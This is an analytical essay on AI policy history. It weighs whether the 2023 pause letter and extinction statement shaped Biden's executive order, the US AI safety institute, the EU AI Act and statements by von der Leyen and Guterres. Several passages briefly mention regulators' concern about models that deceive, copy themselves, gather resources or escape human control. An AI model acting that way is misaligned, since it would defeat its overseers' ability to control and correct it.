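For the time being, the duty applied to models whose training used more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform $10^{20}$ operations per second had to report those as well. The two general limits fit together:

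$$\frac{10^{26}\text{ operations}}{10^{20}\text{ operations per second}}=10^{6}\text{ seconds}\approx 11.6\text{ days}$$

The smallest reportable cluster, running at its theoretical maximum speed, could finish the smallest reportable training run in under two weeks. At 40 percent of that speed, it would need about a month. Computation is a crude measure of danger, and a June 2026 order sorts models by their cyber capabilities instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

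The pause letter had asked governments to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Two days after it became public, the Future of Life Institute suggested total computation as the measure. The order's reporting rules match the letter more closely than any other part of the order, but they only required reports and did not let officials stop a training run.

| Part of the order | What it called for | Nearest request or concern in the statements | Other visible source |
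|---|---|---|---|
| Large models and clusters | Reports on training, security, safety tests and computing power | Pause letter: tracking of both | Drafts by staff of the think tank RAND |
| Biological risks | Studies of misuse; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Extinction statement: pandemics, as a comparison | RAND's warnings to the Senate |
| Synthetic content | A report and then guidance on watermarks and labels | Pause letter: watermarking | Biden's reaction to fake images and voices |
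| Civil rights | Scrutiny of AI screening in housing, among other things | None | A 2022 White House blueprint; civil rights groups |
| Workers | Job training; a voice for unions | Pause letter: institutions to handle disruption | Labour groups |
| Privacy | Wider use of privacy-protecting technology | None | A national privacy bill that failed in 2022 |

Similarities between the statements and the order can be misleading evidence of influence. The pause letter asked for watermarking and the order promoted it, but Boak and O'Brien report for the Associated Press that Biden made labels and watermarks a priority because of fake images and sounds, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from callers who imitate a relative's voice. The order's biological provisions also have less in common with the statements than they seem to. Neither statement mentions the use of AI to make biological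 weapons, and the extinction statement mentions pandemics only as a comparison for how seriously the world should take AI.

### What the White House had already done

In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on problems such as algorithms that unfairly deny people credit. The executive order lists the blueprint among the steps its civil rights policy builds on, along with a framework for managing AI risks and a February 2023 order on racial equity. All three came out before the pause letter, so the letter can't be why the administration cared about discrimination by algorithms.

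Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who watched *Mission: Impossible* with Biden, led the work on the order. Politico's profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, describes a card he gave a colleague in early 2021 with a handwritten list of technology policy problems that ended with AI. By the end of 2022, Congress had failed to pass the privacy bill, and the White House had concluded that it would have to act alone on technology. Biden also thought the government had been too slow to deal with social media. These would have been good reasons for a president to move quickly on AI after ChatGPT even without a letter from scientists.

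### How the White House answered the statements

The pause letter reached the White House within a day. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) of 30 March, a reporter said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. People in the room laughed when the reporter quoted another expert's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. "We have seen the letter," Jean-Pierre said. "We understand what their concerns are." She said the blueprint already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter. She mentioned a "comprehensive process" at least five times and announced nothing new.

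The day after the letter appeared, Jean-Pierre said that a process was under way. Press secretaries often say this, but no one could have developed a policy in response to the letter by then, so her answer is fairly good evidence that officials were already working on AI. It doesn't show what they were planning, and the letter may still have changed their plans.

On 4 April, within a week of the letter's publication, Biden met his council of science advisers. *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023) reports that he said it "remains to be seen" whether AI is dangerous. The remark does not suggest that the letter had alarmed him.

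The reaction to the extinction statement was warmer but no more specific. On 31 May, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023), a reporter asked John Kirby, the council's spokesman, whether the administration took the warning seriously. Kirby said that it had taken AI seriously since coming into office, and pointed to a meeting with company heads earlier that month. He added that AI held both promise and peril. The order's first sentence also pairs "promise" and "peril", but this is a stock phrase that did not come from the statement.

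The next day Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some scientists were "very worried that A.I. can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He said he had heard this at a meeting with eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, according to the Washington Examiner (2023). The statements may still have influenced him indirectly, if some of those scientists had signed one or if that week's headlines about the extinction statement, then two days old, reminded him of the conversation. In London, by contrast, Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement on the day it appeared and later quoted it in full.

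### The meetings of 2023 and the July commitments

That spring Reed invited three experts to the White House, among them Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist. Harris worked at the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up. The visitors told Reed that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that new tools would soon clone voices and exploit flaws in computer code in an instant. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed said the meeting hardened his belief that generative AI could shake the foundations of American life. He worried most that people would no longer be able to tell what was real. He added that the White House worried about homemade biological weapons too, but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

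On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris hosted the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company. In its readout, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and told the companies to act in line with the blueprint. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official introduced the administration's plans by talking about the accelerating pace of innovation and the new tools on the market. That introduction is slightly more likely from a government reacting to ChatGPT and its competitors than from one reacting to a letter, although an official might well prefer not to mention a document that called for a pause.

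At the meeting the White House told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office worked with them on a text, and on 21 July seven companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release. Some critics called the commitments toothless, and officials replied that they were what was possible in a month.

The White House made its request almost four weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted the commitments. It might have made the companies more willing to sign, since two of the four executives at the May meeting, Altman and Amodei, signed both the statement and the commitments. The pause letter could more plausibly have prompted the request, because it called on the labs to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and five weeks later the White House asked some of the same companies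 for rules. But the White House might have asked anyway, since a government that wants quick results and has no new law to enforce will usually start by asking companies for promises.

Biden stayed involved. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, given at a San Francisco hotel, he referred to the same four company heads. At the same hotel in June, he told civil society advocates to take as long as they needed. The cabinet and the science council each discussed AI at two meetings. At a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried out ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. On 26 October, Biden went through the order with his aides in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

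Hurst reported that someone also cited the pause letter at a Senate hearing. The president's staff wrote the order, so that citation could have influenced it only indirectly. The senators' clearest recorded reactions were to witnesses. In May, Altman told Congress that if AI goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023) quotes this remark as a sign that the industry was almost begging for regulation. In September, Mitt Romney said that testimony by a RAND scientist and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

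### Who wrote the reporting rules

RAND is a large think tank that advises the American government. Its head, Jason Matheny, worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House until June 2022. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, worked with him in the White House.

Matheny was warning Congress about AI before either statement existed. He testified to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, three weeks before the pause letter became public (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). In April he told senators that using large models to develop cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation campaigns "poses grave risks" (FCW, 2023, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*). This warning is closer to the order's definition of a dangerous model than anything in the statements.

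On 19 April Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups, and said that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it. Politico reported this in October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and said that Alstott had asked for secrecy because the proposal was not final. The proposal had reached those staffers only three weeks after the pause letter, so Alstott may well have started it before the letter, but he could also have written it quickly because the letter had suddenly given him an audience.

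Much of what is public about RAND's part in the order comes from a critic of RAND, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2024 he wrote to Matheny to demand documents. His letter (Cruz 2024) cites a Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Cruz adds that Matheny admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

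Cruz called the order a plan to control speech and protect large AI companies, so he had reason to make RAND's role sound sinister. Once Republicans were attacking RAND, it had reason to play down its role, although think tanks usually want to be seen as influential. Nobody in the dispute denies that RAND contributed, and the two descriptions of its role are similar, since a recommendation can include draft text.

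Cruz's most specific claim is that the order captured all six recommendations that Alstott had made to Congress. Alstott (2023) gave that testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, on 19 September, six weeks before the signing. The U.S. Senate (2023) record lists two other witnesses that day, both from Washington think tanks. Even if all six recommendations match, the testimony need not have influenced the order. If RAND staff were already helping the White House, Alstott may have recommended measures that he had already drafted privately or knew were coming. And if many experts were recommending the same things, the match is weaker evidence that his testimony had any influence.

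A second report from critics concerns Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, describes how Matheny brought him in from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the centre, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had also invested in Anthropic. The university kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule, that he had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides, and that Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

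The documents are about hiring and don't show what Buchanan contributed to the order. The policy the article credits to him is the restriction of chip exports to China. The article also notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. The dates are more useful than the allegation because they show that the administration hired someone to work on AI policy well before any open letter called for it. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, so he must have hired Buchanan at least nine months before the pause letter.

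Any resemblance between the order and the extinction statement is weaker evidence of influence because Open Philanthropy funded both the Center for AI Safety and RAND. It gave the Center $5.2 million in late 2022, and RAND more than $15 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's spokesman said the money had no bearing on its recommendations. But Open Philanthropy presumably supported both organisations because it saw them as useful against the same dangers, so their ideas could resemble each other even if nobody at RAND had paid any attention to the extinction statement.

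Others besides RAND contributed to the order. Reed called Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser with a background in financial regulation, a "driving force" behind it. Aides told ABC News that Barack Obama had also helped (Landers and Barr, 2023, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*). Labour and civil rights groups pressed hard for the parts that concerned them.

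### New ideas, or a better reception for old ones?

The statements could have influenced the order in two ways, each of which would have left different evidence in the records. Officials might have taken some of the order's content from the statements, such as the idea of tracking large training runs from the pause letter. Or officials might already have had the content, and the statements made their superiors more willing to accept it.

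| Evidence | If the statements supplied the rules | If they helped insiders' rules through | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from before 29 March | No reporting rules, or very different ones | Rules much like the final ones | No dated drafts |
| Notes sent with the drafts | Name the letter as the source of an idea | Name the statements as a reason to act now | None |
| Other departments' comments | Treat the rules as new | Objections fade after the statements | None |
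| Officials' recollections | "We got it from the letter" | "The letter made it easier to get approval" | Detailed accounts that mention neither |

Almost all the evidence for the first claim is the match on computing power. RAND's involvement weakens that evidence, and some invented numbers can illustrate by how much. The example starts with a 20 percent chance that the pause letter supplied the reporting rules, and assumes that if it did, the order had an 80 percent chance of including such rules. Without RAND or anyone like it, the rules might have had a 20 percent chance of appearing even if the letter had not supplied them. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the claim's probability to 50 percent. But with former White House officials already offering drafts, the chance of the rules appearing without the letter might have been 70 percent. The ratio is then only about 1.1, and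 the claim's probability rises from 20 percent to 22.

The letter's more distinctive requests had less success. Biden did not call for a pause, and the order created no dedicated regulator and no new liability for harm. Its details suggest that people who worked on national security wrote it. For example, it set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data and planned to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The order's references to deception and self-copying are the closest it comes to the letter's warning about losing control of AI. But researchers who study extreme risks had discussed both for years, so the references could have come from almost anyone in that field.

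The second claim is more plausible. Matheny and Alstott had ideas and contacts, and a warning signed by famous scientists might have helped them with officials who thought the subject was science fiction. At the end of May, a White House spokesman answered a question about human extinction by saying that the administration took AI "extremely seriously", and no laughter was recorded. This is weak evidence, because the two briefings had different speakers and differently worded questions. ChatGPT alone could also have made officials more receptive.

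Any new readiness had limited effect. Alstott had proposed licences, but the administration required only reports. It based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence. A licensing system would probably have needed an act of Congress.

The best evidence against both claims is what the people involved said about their reasons. Reed gave interviews to the Associated Press and Politico, and neither article credits the statements with any part in the order. Both mention cloned voices and the government's failures on social media. If a letter had changed Reed's mind, one of the reporters would probably have mentioned it, since the Associated Press article included even a Tom Cruise film. But officials prefer to credit their own judgement. Reed also had a motive not to mention a letter, because he had allies in the civil rights movement who thought that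 talk of extinction distracted people from existing harms.

More records may become public, and sooner than in Britain. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request papers from Biden's White House starting in January 2030, although confidential advice can stay closed for up to 12 years after a president leaves office. Departments such as Commerce must answer requests now, and RAND may have given Cruz documents about its role. The most useful record would be the earliest dated draft of the reporting rules, because a draft written before 29 March would show that the rules did not come from the letter.

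### The American AI safety institute

The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, a week after Sunak had announced the British one. In February 2024 the administration chose Kelly to run it. In a statement in The Washington Times (2024), she described the institute's job as writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing fundamental research.

The executive order had already assigned much of this work. Section 4 gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests and start an effort to develop benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't create an institute to do so. The department would have needed a team for these tasks, so some American testing body was likely that winter even if Britain had never held a summit.

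The summit better explains the institute's name and the date of its announcement. Wang's advice to look at the details of an outcome is useful here, because a department that only needed staff for technical tasks had no particular reason to call them an AI safety institute or to announce them that week. Harris was going to Bletchley, and the government of the country with most of the leading labs would not have wanted to arrive with less to show than its host. The same pressure probably affected the order. Biden reviewed it with his aides on the day Sunak gave his speech about the British institute, and signed it the following Monday. But Biden had been demanding speed for months, and it would have been strange to sign a major order on AI the week after a summit on the subject.

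If the extinction statement helped to bring about the summit, and the summit prompted the American institute, then the statement influenced US policy indirectly. If there was a 40 percent chance that the summit depended on the statement, and a 50 percent chance that the institute in turn depended on the summit, then the chance that the institute depended on the statement by this route is 20 percent. Both figures are guesses, and the second may be too high, since the order had already created work for an institute to do. Planning papers from the Commerce Department would help to show whether the summit prompted the institute. If officials were already designing an institute before Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the summit was not the reason for it.

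## What changed when European leaders quoted the statements?

European politicians responded to the two statements more openly than officials in Washington did. In April 2023, the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who were negotiating the EU's AI Act answered the pause letter with an open letter. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament. These politicians clearly knew of the statements, but they may have acted the same way without them. The AI Act is a good test of this because the EU had been working on it since 2021 and many drafts are now public.

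### The reply to the pause letter

Only twelve MEPs signed the April letter, though people often describe it as the European Parliament's reply. They included the two rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. The other ten were also working on the Act, for political groups ranging from the Greens to the conservatives.

In the European Parliament's *A call to action on very powerful AI* (2023), the MEPs shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with its "core message", but they took this to mean that powerful AI needed significant political attention, which was milder than the letter's request that labs stop training larger models. The MEPs did not endorse a pause, and four days earlier Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) had reported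 that the negotiators rejected one. Tudorache called the proposed pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News.

The MEPs promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They also called on von der Leyen and Biden to convene a high-level global summit to agree on principles for controlling very powerful AI. The pause letter had not asked governments for a summit, so the MEPs probably added that proposal themselves. Sunak hosted a summit in November, although the MEPs had not addressed their call to him.

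In their reply, the MEPs also wrote that the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work" on the Act. They mentioned the pause letter only in the next paragraph. Because people who answer a letter usually like to flatter its senders, this order is modest evidence that AI products had influenced the MEPs more than the letter had.

### Von der Leyen's address

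In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, von der Leyen spoke briefly about AI, alongside wind power, Chinese electric cars, migration and the war in Ukraine. She said that AI would improve healthcare and raise productivity, but that people should not underestimate "the very real threats". She then read out the extinction statement, which she attributed to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts.

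Von der Leyen wanted Europe to lead on a global framework for AI with three parts:

- *Guardrails.* The Parliament and the national governments should finish the AI Act quickly.
- *Governance.* A global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts should advise governments on AI's risks and benefits. Her model was the IPCC, the UN panel that summarises climate science.
- *Innovation.* The EU would let AI start-ups train their models on its supercomputers.

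She also said that the Commission would ask AI companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force.

Of the three main proposals, only the expert panel both seems new and is relevant to the warning about extinction. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in her 2019 political programme, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Opening up the supercomputers would help more companies train models, which may be good industrial policy but does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

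### When general-purpose AI entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a system that screened job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. In *A law for foundation models* (2023), Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the twelve MEPs, explained that the EU had borrowed the idea of sorting by intended use from product safety law, where it worked well for products such as toasters.

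The rules changed several times before and after the pause letter. The Council in the table is the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. Its presidency rotates among them every six months.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Council draft, Slovenian presidency | Exempt |
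| May 2022 | Council draft, French presidency | Some duties for systems that others might put to high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Similar duties, with the details left to the Commission |
| 14 March 2023 | Rapporteurs' proposal in the Parliament | External audits, documentation of remaining risks, checks for bias |
| *29 March 2023* | *The pause letter becomes public* | |
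| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's adopted position | Nine duties for developers of foundation models |
| December 2023 | Agreement between the Parliament and the Council | Basic duties for most models, stricter ones for the most powerful |

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) was the first Council draft to mention general-purpose AI, and it exempted it from the rules. The French presidency reversed this six months later, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. In the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the governments then agreed that the Commission would work out how the rules applied. They adopted this version six days after the release of ChatGPT, but these provisions had not changed since September. So neither ChatGPT nor the pause letter explains why European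 governments first wanted to regulate general-purpose AI.

The Future of Life Institute's early lobbying may have had some influence at this stage. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* places the institute's first position paper on the subject shortly before the French draft. The institute argued that companies could apply general-purpose systems to new areas faster than the EU could pass laws, so the Act should cover such systems by default. Later in 2022 it published an open letter in which ten civil society groups asked for duties on developers. The American government and European software associations lobbied against such duties that year, so the dispute was well under way before most people had heard of it.

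The Parliament moved later than the Council. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (Reuters, 2023) reported that in February 2023 Tudorache said generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth, and that he was more afraid of Big Brother than of the Terminator. But by 14 March he and Benifei had proposed the external audits and other duties in the table, as *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) described. Tudorache therefore changed his mind at least two weeks before the pause letter became public. GPT-4 can't have persuaded him either, because OpenAI released it on the day of the proposal. He most likely changed his mind because of ChatGPT's popularity.

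### What changed after the pause letter

The MEPs settled their text on foundation models in 11 days. According to Reuters, Tudorache and Benifei opened this last round on 17 April, the same day the twelve MEPs signed their reply to the pause letter. They proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material used to train their models. Axel Voss, the MEP Zenner worked for, wanted companies to get permission from copyright holders first, but his colleagues rejected that as too restrictive. The political groups reached a deal on 27 April, and in June the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

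The rules for foundation models went into a new Article 28b. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test their models for safety and security, and write documentation for companies that built on them. Zenner called the article the result of "a first brainstorming" at the end of the Parliament's negotiations.

Little of this came from the pause letter, which did not mention copyright. The letter did call for auditing, but the Parliament's position on auditing seems to have softened after the letter came out. The rapporteurs had proposed external audits in March, while the June text relied on developers' internal quality management and gave independent experts a looser role. Zenner expected outside oversight to be one of the most heated issues in the coming talks with the Council.

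Other experts were pressing the Parliament. On 13 April, a group of researchers urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). In a brief published by the AI Now Institute, they argued that developers should answer for their data and design choices. Article 28b is closer to that brief than to the pause letter.

Journalists in Brussels mostly pointed to ChatGPT. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reported that new systems had led the MEPs to reconsider their plans and postpone a committee vote. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) said the chatbot's rise had "brutally disrupted the debate". An academic study, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), gives the same explanation, but it cites Zenner and Euractiv's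 reporter, so it is weaker evidence than a fully independent account.

The letter may still have made it easier for the MEPs to agree. After they had all promised in public to write rules for foundation models, any of them would have found it awkward to block those rules. Tudorache told Reuters that he was "positively surprised" by how easily they agreed. But they made the promise on the same day the drafting began, so they may have promised what they already intended to do.

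### From June to December

The Act's best-known feature, stricter rules for the most powerful models, only appeared during the talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Commission suggested two levels of rules at a meeting on 2 and 3 October, less than three weeks after von der Leyen read out the extinction statement. The dates suggest that her fear of extinction might have led to the stricter rules, but they do not prove it.

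But others had proposed the idea before her speech, for different reasons. Zenner argued after the June vote that Article 28b would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they could afford to comply and smaller companies could not. He wanted the article to cover only "systemic" foundation models, which the Commission would identify by measures such as training computation and number of users. He modeled this on the EU's law on online platforms, which has extra rules for the largest ones. Zenner knew of both statements and discussed the fear of extinction, but thought the AI Act was a poor fit for that problem and that governments should address it internationally. Open Future, which wanted to protect open-source developers, had suggested something similar in July.

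In November the talks nearly failed. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), and the French company Mistral complained about the cost of complying. Three of Europe's largest governments would hardly have asked for weaker rules if the statements had convinced them that AI might cause human extinction.

The 28 November draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) placed a model in the stricter category if its training had used more than $10^{26}$ operations, or if at least 10,000 business users in the EU had access to it. Biden had signed an order with the same computing threshold four weeks earlier, so the drafters may have copied the figure. The final agreement lowered it to $10^{25}$. France thought the threshold was too low but eventually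 accepted it.

The November draft defined systemic risk as serious harm to the economy or society, including risks to national security and public health, but the definition did not include extinction. One of the final Act's recitals, which explain its rules, does mention models that escape human control or copy themselves. It refers to concerns identified in "international approaches", which probably means the Bletchley summit and the G7's work. If so, the extinction statement may have had a small indirect influence on the Act through the summit.

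The agreement gave the pause letter's organisers some of what they had asked for, including an AI Office to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and a requirement that companies make AI-generated content recognisable. Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the three governments' approach. But much of the Parliament's approach predated the pause letter.

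### Did the warning shape von der Leyen's plans?

Von der Leyen may have quoted the extinction statement because it had put AI risk on her agenda, or because she wanted a striking sentence to support plans she already had. Her earlier speeches and drafts could help distinguish between these explanations.

| Evidence | If the statement shaped her plans | If she borrowed it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
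| Plans from before 30 May | Her main proposals are missing | The same proposals, with other reasons | The Act was there; the origin of the panel is unclear |
| G20 remarks, 10 September | The panel is a response to the warning | The panel appears without the warning | The panel appears; extinction does not |
| Content of the proposals | Aimed at extreme risks | Useful whatever the risk | Mostly useful whatever the risk |
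| Drafts of the address | Built around the warning from the start | The quotation comes in late | None |

Three days before the address, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), von der Leyen had already called for a body similar to the IPCC and a global framework for AI risks. She did not quote the extinction statement, but she said it was telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted political leaders to regulate. That remark fits Altman's Senate testimony or the pause letter better than the extinction statement, which did not mention regulation.

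She made the case for the panel at the G20 without the quotation, which slightly favours the view that she borrowed the quotation. But she spoke more than three months after the statement appeared, so it could already have influenced her. A speech or memo from before 30 May that proposed the panel would be much stronger evidence that she borrowed the quotation.

She was almost certainly borrowing the statement to support the AI Act, since the Commission had proposed the law two years earlier. The supercomputer plan is also easy to explain without the statement. The statement could have contributed to the panel, and it obviously influenced how she presented all three. Quoting it let her say that AI developers thought AI was dangerous too.

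### The UN secretary-general

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded to the extinction statement sooner. On 12 June, 13 days after it appeared, he told reporters that the alarm about generative AI was loudest among its developers, and that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. He did not name the statement, but he almost certainly meant it, given the timing and the comparison. He also overstated it, since the signatories had called for the risk to be a priority alongside nuclear war and had not said that the two were equally dangerous.

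Guterres said that the world must take the warnings seriously. He announced plans for an advisory body on AI and welcomed the idea of an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI's leaders had publicly suggested such an agency on 22 May, eight days before the extinction statement, so he could have got the idea without the statement. The statement may have made him more willing to endorse the proposal, even though it came from a company that the agency would have to inspect.

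## What would governments have done without the statements?

The best way to measure a warning's effect would be to compare governments that heard it with governments that didn't. Economists often do this with taxes and minimum wages that one state adopts and its neighbour does not. The 2023 statements reached every government at once, so only looser comparisons are possible. One is with government reactions to ChatGPT that had little to do with either statement. Another is with open letters that campaigners published when no new model was alarming governments.

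### Why the usual statistical methods fail

*Difference-in-differences* takes the change in a place where something happened and subtracts the change over the same period in a place where it did not:

$$\text{effect}=\left(Y_{\text{Britain}}^{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{Britain}}^{\text{before}}\right)-\left(Y_{\text{other}}^{\text{after}}-Y_{\text{other}}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

In an invented example, British ministers give 2 speeches a month about the dangers of AI before the pause letter and 12 a month afterwards. In another country, where nobody has heard of the letter, the number rises from 2 to 7. ChatGPT could explain a rise of 5 in both countries, and the letter could explain the other 5 of Britain's 10 extra speeches a month. This calculation assumes that without the letter, the number of speeches would have risen by the same amount in both countries.

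But newspapers reported the letter almost everywhere. If it added 5 speeches a month in both countries, the other country would have gone from 2 to 12 as well, and the formula would give an effect of zero. If it added 5 in Britain and 3 in the other country, the formula would give 2. The method can show that one government reacted more than another, but not how much they all reacted.

*Synthetic control* is for cases where no single place makes a good comparison. The researcher builds an artificial place from a weighted average of several real ones, chosen to closely match the place being studied before the event, and then measures how much the two differ afterward. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used it to study a tobacco control programme that California voters approved in 1988. They built their artificial California mainly from Utah, Nevada and Montana. By 2000, annual cigarette sales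 were about 26 packs per person lower in the real California than in the artificial one.

A study of one state's tobacco programme excluded states that had introduced large programmes of their own, because they could not show what happens without one. By the same rule, a study of the pause letter would have to exclude every country whose officials had read about it, which would leave few, if any, for comparison.

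There are also too few cases. To check that their result was not luck, the economists repeated the calculation for each of the 38 remaining states as if that state had passed the law, and California stood out more than any of them. That would happen by chance one time in 39. If Britain stood out most among the seven members of the G7, the chance would be one in seven, which is too high for most researchers to accept the result as a finding.

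The governments did not act independently either. Ulnicane describes the early governance of generative AI as "polycentric", with overlapping centres of decision-making that collaborate, and finds that a few rich countries dominated this governance. Britain and the United States helped to write the G7's documents while they were preparing their own policies. If the letter had persuaded one government, that government could have persuaded the others, and a researcher who treated each as a separate case would count one success several times.

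A researcher could instead follow a single government over time and look for a jump after the letter. But the letter came soon after GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in between, so monthly figures would put all three events in March. Daily figures could separate their effects on newspaper coverage, but not on policy, because governments make it too slowly.

Comparing countries by their exposure to the statements looks more promising, since some had many more signatories than others. But the countries with more signatories also had more AI companies and researchers, and so more reasons to act anyway. Having famous signatories at home also did not guarantee a strong response. Bengio and Hinton both live in Canada, yet the Canadian government's main response in 2023 was a voluntary code for generative AI, and it did not promise a safety institute until April 2024.

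### Italy, China and the G7

The clearest example of a government acting on ChatGPT independently of the pause letter is Italy's order against OpenAI. On 31 March 2023, two days after the letter became public, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, did not check users' ages and had recently leaked some users' information. These complaints were all about the product, and the authority could hardly have put the case together in two days.

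China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April. Companies would have to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and would be responsible for its output, which would have to be truthful and reflect "core socialist values". The pause letter had been published 13 days earlier, which is very little time to write a regulation, and these requirements do not resemble what the letter had asked for.

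OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Baidu had presented its own chatbot in March, and Alibaba unveiled one on the day the draft came out. The draft shows less clearly than Italy's order that ChatGPT alone could prompt action, because China had already adopted rules on AI-generated images, video and text in November 2022. Its regulator might have gone on to write rules for chatbots even if ChatGPT had failed.

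At their summit in May, the G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima process, a series of talks on generative AI whose listed subjects were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The pause letter had come out almost eight weeks earlier, and the extinction statement followed ten days later. The letter may have helped to put AI on the agenda, but the list did not include losing control of AI, the most distinctive concern in the letter.

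Academic accounts of this period also begin with the release of generative AI products. Ulnicane's *Governance fix for generative AI?* traces the first international initiatives to ChatGPT, which anyone could try and which raised urgent questions about copyright, disinformation and discrimination. David Leslie and Antonella Perini's *Future Shock* describes an international policy crisis that followed the rush to commercialise generative AI. People grew more worried about the harm it could do, while regulators lacked the staff and enforceable laws to deal with it. On this account, governments would have been under pressure to be seen to act in 2023 even without the statements.

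### Would ChatGPT have led governments to extreme risks?

The Italian, Chinese and G7 responses all dealt with what a chatbot could already do, such as leak data, copy an author's work or state falsehoods. A minister who had only tried ChatGPT would probably have had similar concerns. The risk of human extinction is much harder to infer from a chatbot that invents legal citations, and most people need someone to explain it.

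The G7 took part of that step on 30 October, when it published a code of conduct that asked companies to look for risks such as help with biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that copy themselves. None of these had been on the list of subjects in May. The extinction statement came out in between, and this is the change one would expect if it had shifted governments' attention.

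But the clause on models that copy themselves suggests another route. It closely resembles one in the commitments that seven companies had made at the White House in July, and American officials took part in the G7 talks. The idea also predates the statement. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, it published a report on whether the model could help someone make chemical weapons or could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Officials who read that report would have learned about extreme risks two weeks before the pause letter.

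China's 2021 ethics code for AI already said that the technology should always remain under human control, so China did not need the statements to adopt that position.

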